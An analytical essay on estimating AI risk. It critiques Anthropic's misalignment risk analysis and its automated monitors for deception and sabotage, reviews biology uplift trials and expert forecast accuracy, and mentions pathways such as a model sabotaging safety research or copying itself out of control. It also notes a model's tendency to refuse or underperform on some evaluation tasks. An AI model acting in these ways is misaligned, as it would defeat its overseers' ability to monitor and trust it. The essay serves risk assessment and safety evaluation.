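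*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied what people do when a list leaves something out. Participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. The full diagram had six named causes, such as a weak battery and a faulty ignition system, and a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% to that branch. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named causes missing, so they should have included the probability of those causes in "all other problems".

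| Diagram | "All other problems" should have received | It received |
|---|---|---|
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Without battery, fuel system and engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Participants moved only a small part of the missing probability. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions, although they surely knew about omitted causes such as a run-down battery. Redelmeier and colleagues found a milder version of this effect among doctors who considered a patient with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two diagnoses and "none of the above" gave the last option 50%. Other doctors saw three additional diagnoses, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

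When a car has failed to start, the probabilities of the possible causes must add up to 100%, so leaving some out makes the others look more common. The pathways in a risk model have no fixed total, so leaving one out makes the estimate too low by whatever that pathway would have added. This counteracts the inflation from unpacking, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

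Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 faces this problem in its analysis of misalignment, meaning behaviour by a model that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. They include deliberately poor work on safety research, a model copying itself out of the company's control, and interference with decisions in major governments. The analysis divides the total expected harm into three terms:

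total = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

The company's February report also had eight pathways and a section on others. Giving the remaining risk its own term is good practice because it lets readers see that the remainder exists. But the report argues that this term is low mostly because the staff tried hard to think of other pathways and the eight cover what they could think of. It states this as a claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient". The car experiment suggests that failing to think of other pathways is weak evidence that the remaining risk is low.

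The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the list is useful but denies that ruling out its eight pathways rules out all others. Anthropic knew about these eight when it designed its defences, so success against them is poor evidence about dangers it did not anticipate. The list also affects Anthropic's automated monitors, which flag anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways, along with more general signs such as deception and sabotage. Mowshowitz suggests that the monitors should also flag anything they can't explain. This seems a good idea, since it doesn't require anyone to name the danger first.

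Recent events suggest that the remainder deserves more weight. Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the structure of the analysis does not deal directly with cyber risks. To account for the incidents, Anthropic had to adjust the overall rating from outside that structure.

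Outside reviewers may also miss pathways that the company left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the analysis for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal report, so they started from the company's list of pathways, as the mechanics started from an incomplete diagram. A reviewer who listed possible pathways before opening the report would be a better check.

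Within the eight pathways, Anthropic multiplies again to get the expected harm from each kind of misalignment, which is the probability that it occurs, times the harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Many of the arguments for low values depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one did. The terms are therefore related in the same way as the steps in the skilled-attacker example.

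A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models can hide what they do. If they can, the probability of severe misalignment is 20% and safeguards miss 80% of the harm. If they can't, the probability is 1% and safeguards miss 5%. The averages are about 2% and 9%, and multiplying them gives 0.17% as the share of potential harm that remains. The correct figure is 0.85%, about five times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case in which the models can hide what they do. Estimating the risk separately for each case and then weighting the results by the probability of each case would be clearer.

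### Asking for the total instead

In an online discussion in 2026, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked Jakub Krys of SaferAI whether the company's many narrow questions give better estimates than describing a new AI model to experts and asking them for the yearly damage. Roger guessed that the direct question would do better. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more on security. A risk model that multiplies fixed numbers leaves out both effects, which an expert can take into account when judging the total.

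Krys agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they were static, and that treating all the parameters as independent was a limitation. Statistical methods can represent the connections between parameters, but the experts would have to estimate additional parameters, and poor estimates of those could make the result worse. Krys doubted that experts would handle the connections better in their heads. In SaferAI's workshops, the experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and had agreed on them more readily.

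Roger thought easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps combine or about something the organisers never asked. Organisers hide that disagreement when they use their own model to combine the answers. Krys replied that experts asked for a total may be picturing different scenarios, and that narrow questions make it possible to separate such misunderstandings from real differences of opinion. Krys also granted that letting experts keep their own interpretations might usefully average over many assumptions, and said that SaferAI had not tested this.

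Roger's argument about hidden disagreement seems right, and it poses a serious problem for anyone who treats a risk model's output as the experts' view. But to decide which safeguard to build, a company has to know which step contributes most to the risk, and a single overall estimate doesn't show that. Roger, too, wanted experts to explain their estimates, with explicit calculations where useful, so that others could check the reasoning.

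Experiments on decomposition give mixed results. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people make 1,078 estimates of quantities with known values, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting the problem improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For other quantities, it often made the estimates worse. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked for whole probability distributions and found no clear gain in accuracy or calibration. Krys cited a textbook that refers to three older studies favouring narrower questions, but was not sure that those studies apply to models of AI risk.

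The yearly risk of a catastrophic attack is extreme and very uncertain, so MacGregor and Armstrong's result counts in favour of splitting it into steps. But their participants multiplied parts that together made up the whole, and nobody can guarantee this for a risk model. The model may omit a pathway or treat related steps as independent, and accurate estimates for each step would not correct either error.

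Krys would like to ask experts for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step, and use the direct answers to find out where the detailed model is unrealistic. SaferAI had not done so because experts' time is scarce and expensive. But one extra question would take each expert little time, and the organisers should ask it first so that the calculated total can't anchor the answer. If an expert's direct answer is 1% a year but their probabilities for the steps multiply to 0.01%, the organisers can ask which routes to success the expert had in mind that the model leaves out.

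## What does an uplift trial measure, and what does it leave to judgment?

Experts who estimate the risk of an attack step by step have to guess how much a model helps at each step, but for some steps researchers can measure the help. In an uplift trial, they give people a task, let a randomly chosen group use an AI model, and compare its results with those of a group using only ordinary tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for such effects because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

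### How the design changes the result

Researchers assign people at random because those who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't. If the most able volunteers choose the model, their own ability will look like uplift. But random assignment reliably evens out such differences only in large groups. In a group of six, one exceptional person can change the average substantially.

The comparison group should have the tools that people would otherwise use. If researchers block too many useful websites, the model will look more helpful than it is. It is now easier to make the opposite mistake and let the comparison group get some of the model's help, which shrinks the measured effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, that participants may use commercial models after hours, and that people who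 know each other may share what they learn.

The result also depends on participants' skill. If a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, or so easy that nearly everyone succeeds, with or without a model, the trial will show little uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. The company saw no uplift, but the people without a model did surprisingly well, which left little room for any. Skilled people need less help than novices but are better at noticing when a model is wrong. Training people to use the model will usually raise the effect, but if only the model group is trained, some of the difference may come from the training rather than the model.

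A trial run with safeguards on measures how much the model helps someone who can't get past those safeguards, because refusals lower the measured effect. Removing the safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets around its restrictions. Anthropic removes them for its trials. It noticed that the version of Claude Mythos 5 it used still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a few biology tasks, but did not think this changed its conclusions.

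A short trial can exaggerate uplift if the model mainly helps people start sooner, because the control group might have caught up later. It can also hide uplift if nobody has time to finish. Counting only complete successes will also miss help with the early stages, while counting partial progress may overstate uplift by including work that leads nowhere.

Participants know whether they have a model, but researchers can hide this from the people who assess the work. Otherwise, assessors who expect the model to help may see an improvement that isn't there. Researchers can also preregister the trial by recording the main outcome and the planned analysis before they see any results. This stops them from measuring many outcomes and reporting the one with the largest effect.

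*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third group in which the model does the task alone, to show how much of its ability people manage to use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, and 47 with science backgrounds did programming tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on most of the tests that experts had also taken. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. Measured uplift could therefore rise as people learn to use models well, even if the models stay the same.

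### The Active Site trial

Laboratory work gave a very different result. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran what was then the largest public trial of how AI models affect novices' work in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence but involved nothing that could cause disease (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They received goals but no instructions. Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

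All participants took the same four-hour course on using models before they were randomly assigned to groups. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples, so the staff who assessed them did not know which group each came from. The researchers had preregistered the main outcome, completing all three core tasks. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the standard for one of these tasks to match what their own staff could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three developers, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design. Blinding and preregistration reduce the risk that a funder's interests influence the result.

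| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, from all five combined | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main outcome, but this doesn't show that the models had no effect. The interval includes both a three-quarters cut in the success rate and a 2.6-fold increase. So few people succeeded that three more successes in the model group would have turned an apparent fall of about a fifth into a rise of nearly 40%.

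Suppose the true success rates were 4% without a model and 8% with one. The researchers would then expect about three successes in the internet group and six in the model group. But in nearly one in five such trials, the model group would by chance do no better than the internet group, even though the model doubles the success rate.

The researchers had expected many more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed roughly 350 people per group.

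The same result is more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation from the counts in the table gives a 95% interval for the change in success rate with a model, from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. In the earlier bioterrorism estimate, Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had assumed a 10-point rise among science graduates. The trial is evidence against a rise that large from mid-2025 models, at least within eight weeks, though it can't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

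Other outcomes suggest that the AI models helped somewhat. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 86% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered one. However, the alternative statistical models they tried gave broadly similar combined estimates.

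People with models also got further. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. People with models also successfully grew cells about six days earlier. The 21 results overlap as evidence, because someone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Even so, an attacker with more than eight weeks might turn faster progress into success.

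Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the model group was significantly better at growing cells. Without preregistration, Hong and colleagues could have chosen this as their main outcome afterwards and announced a clear benefit.

The researchers could not tell how much of the shortfall came from the models and how much from the participants. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practice might have helped, although participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

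### How large an effect should a trial rule out?

Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers not to treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend deciding in advance how large an effect would be tolerable, then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. They also recommend recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

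They give a fivefold increase as an example of such an effect. The Active Site trial is reassuring by that standard, since the upper end of its interval is 2.62. But a company worried about a doubling couldn't tell from the same data whether one had occurred. A fivefold increase from 6.6% would mean that a third of novices completed the core tasks, so a fivefold limit seems too lax for this trial, though choosing the limit is a judgment that can't be made by statistical methods.

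*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. It favors detailed descriptions of how a model changes what people do, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions are useful, and the records of Active Site's participants helped explain why the models did not help more. But a company with a capability threshold must decide whether a model has crossed it, and for this it needs an estimate of the size of the effect.

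### When experts grade written plans

Companies rarely have eight weeks to spare before a release. In an essay for METR (2026), Righetti writes that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and that the trial took more than a year of work by a team of four. The $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle, since it was comparable to the cost of developing a leading set of biology test questions.

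Companies can test more quickly by asking people to write a plan and having experts grade it. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave an average score of 63% to participants with Claude Opus 4 and 25% to those with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had set its cut-off for concern at 2.8 but doesn't explain that number in the table that lists it.

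The margin of error on the 63% was 13 points, so the true score could easily have been above the 70% needed to reach the cut-off. The comparison group's score mattered just as much. If it had been 22.5% instead of 25%, 63% would have met the cut-off exactly. Anthropic added its stronger safeguards anyway, which was sensible with a result so close to the cut-off.

The graders' scores suggest that the model improved the plans a great deal, but every participant's plan still contained critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make it fail. A score 2.5 times as high therefore does not mean that an attack is 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

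In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the report published with it. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview users did significantly better than a group with only internet access, but that group had just six members.

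Participants using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which is better than the average for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, which may explain the difference. With about ten people per group, chance could explain it too.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, or 10% of the possible total. It explained this threshold by saying that the procedure was already known and published. This is a reason to demand a good protocol before becoming concerned, but it does not show why the threshold should be 10% rather than 5% or 20%.

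The average number of failures can also hide a large change in the chance of a workable plan. The table shows the chance that a plan has no failures, assuming all 18 are equally likely and independent.

| Average number of failures | Chance of a plan with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's cut-off) | 15% |

The average falls by a third between the two models, but the chance of a plan with no critical failures rises more than twentyfold. By the time the average reaches the cut-off, about one plan in seven has none. These figures are only illustrative, because real failures are related and a careful writer avoids many at once. But a company that tracks the average could badly underestimate how fast the danger is growing.

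Anthropic also ran the model five times without a person, and it averaged 4.0 failures. Trained biologists therefore added nothing measurable to what the model could do alone, and the trial may measure the model's own ability better than it measures how much the model helps people.

### What the graders bring with them

Active Site could measure most of its outcomes with instruments, but experts have to grade written plans, and their expectations may affect the grades. A grader who is worried about AI may be impressed by a fluent, detailed plan, while one who has often caught models making mistakes may grade the same plan more harshly. Even if nobody tells graders which plans had help from a model, they may recognise its style. In its description of the protocol trial, Anthropic doesn't say whether it hid from graders which plans had a model's help. The most direct way to hide this would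 be to have someone rewrite every plan in the same style before grading.

A detailed scoring guide makes graders more consistent, but it can reward longer answers even when they are no more useful to an attacker. On one automated test, Claude Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than older models because its answers were shorter and left out small steps that earned points. Anthropic did not believe the model was less capable.

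Some trials have no comparison group. In a separate exercise with Mythos Preview, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and nobody wrote a plan without it. Anthropic would have been concerned if graders had judged even one plan to be both credible and substantially improved by the model, with results clearly different from those of earlier models. To judge whether a plan was "substantially improved", the graders had to estimate what the same biologists could have done alone. None of the plans met Anthropic's standard. But even if one such biologist in twenty could use the model to write a plan that met it, there would be a 60% chance that a group of ten included none of them.

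More recent exercises have the same weakness. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that pairs of one biologist and one expert in using language models had spent 16 hours with Mythos 5 on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No pair did the work without AI, so the apparent time saving is an expert guess.

Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. With five or six pairs, one strong or weak pair can reverse the order, so the change is not good evidence that Mythos 5.1 is less of a substitute for expertise.

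Experts can also disagree sharply about the same model. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. It would be useful to know what the third chemist asked the model to do.

### From a trial to a real attack

Even a perfect trial would measure only the effect of certain models on certain people doing certain tasks. To use the result for a safety threshold, experts have to extrapolate beyond those models, people and tasks.

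Experts estimating the risk have to decide how far paid volunteers resemble attackers. A determined attacker may persist for years, but also has to work in secret and may lack a good laboratory. An average over 77 novices is also a poor guide to how the few most able people would perform, and those people may account for most of the risk. In the METR essay, Righetti calls for trials with teams of experts but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

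Experts also have to judge how well a harmless task stands in for making a weapon. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them. Each missing step is another chance for an attacker to fail, but also another place where a model could help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on a stand-in task explains at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That could still leave three quarters unexplained, and researchers can't ethically run the final check against a real weapon.

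New models also appear faster than trials can be run and published. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, the models they had tested were at least six months old. Active Site has since prepared a new study of novices, and MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective trainees, says the organisation expects a rich set of data from 2026. Anthropic has concluded from its own assessments that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The Active Site result neither supports nor contradicts this conclusion, because it concerns much weaker models.

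Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. This works only if a company can strengthen its safeguards after a release, so it would not help with a model that anyone can download. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its test scores, based on earlier trials. But researchers would need comparable trials of many models to fit such a formula reliably, and large laboratory trials are still rare.

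Finally, someone has to turn success at a task into a yearly risk, which requires estimates that no trial provides. For example, a trial can't show how many more people would attempt an attack if models made it easier, because the researchers recruit everyone who takes part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This seems plausible if most of the risk comes from people who need little help with laboratory work, but the trial could not test whether it does.

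## How accurate were the experts when results came in?

Nobody can check an estimated 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic against what happens next year. But the Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people who give such estimates to also predict something that could be checked soon. The first was a score on a virology test, and the second was the result of the Active Site trial. Most people underestimated the models on the test and overestimated them in the trial.

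### A score that came years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. With no assumption about AI, the median expert's estimate was 0.3%. Participants also gave estimates for 13 scenarios in which models had reached a particular ability. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists by early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The median expert's estimate for that scenario was 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

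Most participants thought that no model would match the best team until after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news report republished by WISH Pittsburgh. The institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to compare models with human teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. The typical forecast was more than five years too late.

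Part of this error may come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. The institute ran the comparison with human teams only after it had seen the forecasts, so participants had to guess the best team's score as well as the models' progress. Someone who overestimated the virologists would have given too late a date even if they judged the models accurately.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

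In the second study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices in the Active Site trial would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median predictions with the result and with the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

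| | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | +10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | +15 |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | +22 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the other two groups' medians. All three groups of forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the observed rates are uncertain. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about 3% to 14% for the internet group and 2% to 13% for the group with models. The superforecasters' 8% is well inside the first interval, and their 16% is just above the second. The virologists' 30% and 40% are far above both intervals.

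On relative uplift, however, the virologists were the most cautious group in the table. Their medians imply that models make success 1.3 times as likely, very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks by combining evidence from all the tasks. This match is weak evidence that the virologists were right, because the estimate's 95% range runs from 0.69 to 2.35 and also includes the superforecasters' ratio of 2.0. The ratio of two medians also isn't necessarily the uplift that the typical virologist had in mind. So although the trial shows that the virologists expected far too many successes, it doesn't establish which group best judged how much the models help.

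Which error matters more depends on how a company uses the forecast. A risk model like Righetti's uses the share of people who can do the laboratory work with AI. A company that took this share from the virologists' forecasts would overstate it nearly eightfold, even though the virologists expected the smallest relative uplift.

The virologists may have forgotten how hard routine work is for a beginner, but nobody tested this, and it would not explain every error. The trial's planners had consulted experts and run pilot tests, yet more novices than they expected succeeded at growing cells, a skill people usually learn from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus went much worse than they expected.

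The differences between groups have weak statistical support. The institute compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts, on each of the two forecasts, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for novices with models, with a p-value of 0.065. If virologists were really no different from the others, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in 15. The institute also drew repeated random samples from its own forecasters, and the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of them. It calls the ordering robust, which seems too strong for that result. Resampling the forecasters also can't show which group would do best on another trial, because the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters if the novices had turned out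 to be unusually good.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and again estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty respondents left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result best (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists), the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

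There were reasons for the forecasters to make only small revisions, even though they had just been so wrong. The trial tested models from 2025, and the question was about 2028. They also thought laboratory skill was only one part of the risk. When the institute told them to assume that 5% of the novices in a future trial succeeded, their median for outbreak risk was 0.3%. When told to assume that half succeeded, ten times as many, their median was 1.3%, about four times as high.

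It is harder to explain why nine people raised their estimates after such a disappointing result for the models. The second survey also showed participants what the others had predicted, so some of the nine may have moved towards those answers. Overall, the answers became much more similar, but nobody can tell how much of this was due to the trial and how much to seeing other people's predictions.

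### Too slow on tests, too hopeful about people?

Experts may underestimate what models can do on tests and overestimate how much those models help people in practice. Other forecasts give some support to both claims.

The best evidence on how accurately experts forecast AI test performance comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because its questions had fixed dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the first 38 questions with known answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests and in a mathematics competition. For those four, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters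 had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Newer forecasts have mostly been too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026, it asked them how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians between 3 and 4 hours for the three groups. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

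*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a range of forecasts with what happened. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel and expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though the result had not yet been formally validated. Even people who follow the field professionally have trouble keeping up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee, describes a January forecast of the length of task that models would complete half the time, which already seemed much too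 conservative by early March.

Some forecasters have instead expected progress to be faster than it was. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted unusually fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75% with more data. Todd also finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A company could therefore get forecasts that are too fast by choosing the most enthusiastic people for its panel.

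There is less evidence about practical help. The closest parallel to the Active Site forecasts comes from software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and the tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

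Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The novices in the biology trial seem to have learned more from experience. Over the eight weeks, the novices who had models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those who had none became more convinced that models would have helped. Forecasters who have never watched a novice use a model for a task are in much the same position as the novices who had none.

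Both results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. METR, which ran the developer trial, started a new one in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In its February update, METR (2026) calls the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they have to do some of the work without AI. This probably makes the measured benefit too small, since the developers who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse.

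Optimism about practical help may also have little to do with AI. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, people overestimated the effect of whatever the researchers were testing, though their average forecast was still a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that specialists also overestimated how well behavioural interventions work. People who hear that researchers have built a trial around a treatment may assume that it has an effect, in which case experts would have overestimated the benefit of a new textbook too.

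The two biorisk studies can't establish a general bias, partly because each has only one result. Seventy-seven people predicted the outcome of the Active Site trial, but if its tasks were harder than anyone could have known, nearly all of them would have been wrong for the same reason. Their forecasts might have looked reasonable if the trial had lasted six months.

The first study has a different problem. Forecasts that are too slow fail sooner than forecasts that are too fast. Events can prove a forecast of "after 2030" too slow at any time before then, but nobody can prove it too fast until 2031. Participants expected most of the study's 13 abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. When the institute reported its findings, models had reached one of them and probably a second, and these were bound to count as underestimates of progress. It was too early to judge the other forecasts.

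If both tendencies are real, they push a risk estimate in opposite directions. Suppose experts expect half as much progress by 2028 as will happen, but think each bit of progress helps novices twice as much as it does. Their estimate of uplift would then be about right. If a company corrected only the first mistake, for instance by showing its experts the latest test scores, their estimate would be about twice as high as it should be.

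### When the condition came true

Companies could use the first study's 1.5% estimate to judge in advance how much a new ability should worry them, but only if people would believe something near 1.5% once the ability arrived. The second study allows a rough check. The institute ran it after August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. This was the same as the first panel's estimate with no assumption about AI, and a fifth of its estimate for the situation that now existed.

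The first panel's two medians are consistent with each other. Someone who believes both can give the condition at most a 20% chance of coming true, because 20% of 1.5% accounts for the whole 0.3%. That fits experts who mostly expected the condition to be met after 2030. But once it was met, they should have raised their estimate about fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless they had learned something reassuring in the meantime.

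One explanation is that the institute asked different people. The middle half of the second panel's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so replacing a few participants can easily move the median. Superforecasters also made up a larger share of the second panel (39%, compared with 32% of the first), though in the first study their answers had been similar to the experts'.

The definition of the event also changed, which makes the estimates harder to explain. The first panel considered only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, have raised its estimate.

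New safeguards, such as the ASL-3 protections Anthropic had added in May 2025, could explain part of the difference. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the first panel's median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% without protections and 0.4% with them. But those protections went well beyond what one company can do. They included keeping the most capable models out of public download and legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Safeguards can help explain the second panel's answer only if its members expected something similar by 2028.

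The 1.5% may also have been too high to begin with. Working through a list of striking abilities may have pushed answers up, as increasingly hard puzzles may have done in SaferAI's pilot. People who expected an ability after 2030 may have imagined a much more impressive model than the one that arrived. By late 2025, biologists had used models that could beat virologists on the test but still made obvious mistakes.

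Of these explanations, the most likely seem to be that the group of respondents changed and that the first answer was inflated. The published figures can't distinguish between the two, but asking the same people before and after a condition comes true could. The institute's AI panel already makes this possible, since 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered one question about AI's future impact in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. Nobody has published such a comparison for biological risk. Until someone does, a company shouldn't assume that experts who say "1.5% if this happens" will still say 1.5% once it has happened.

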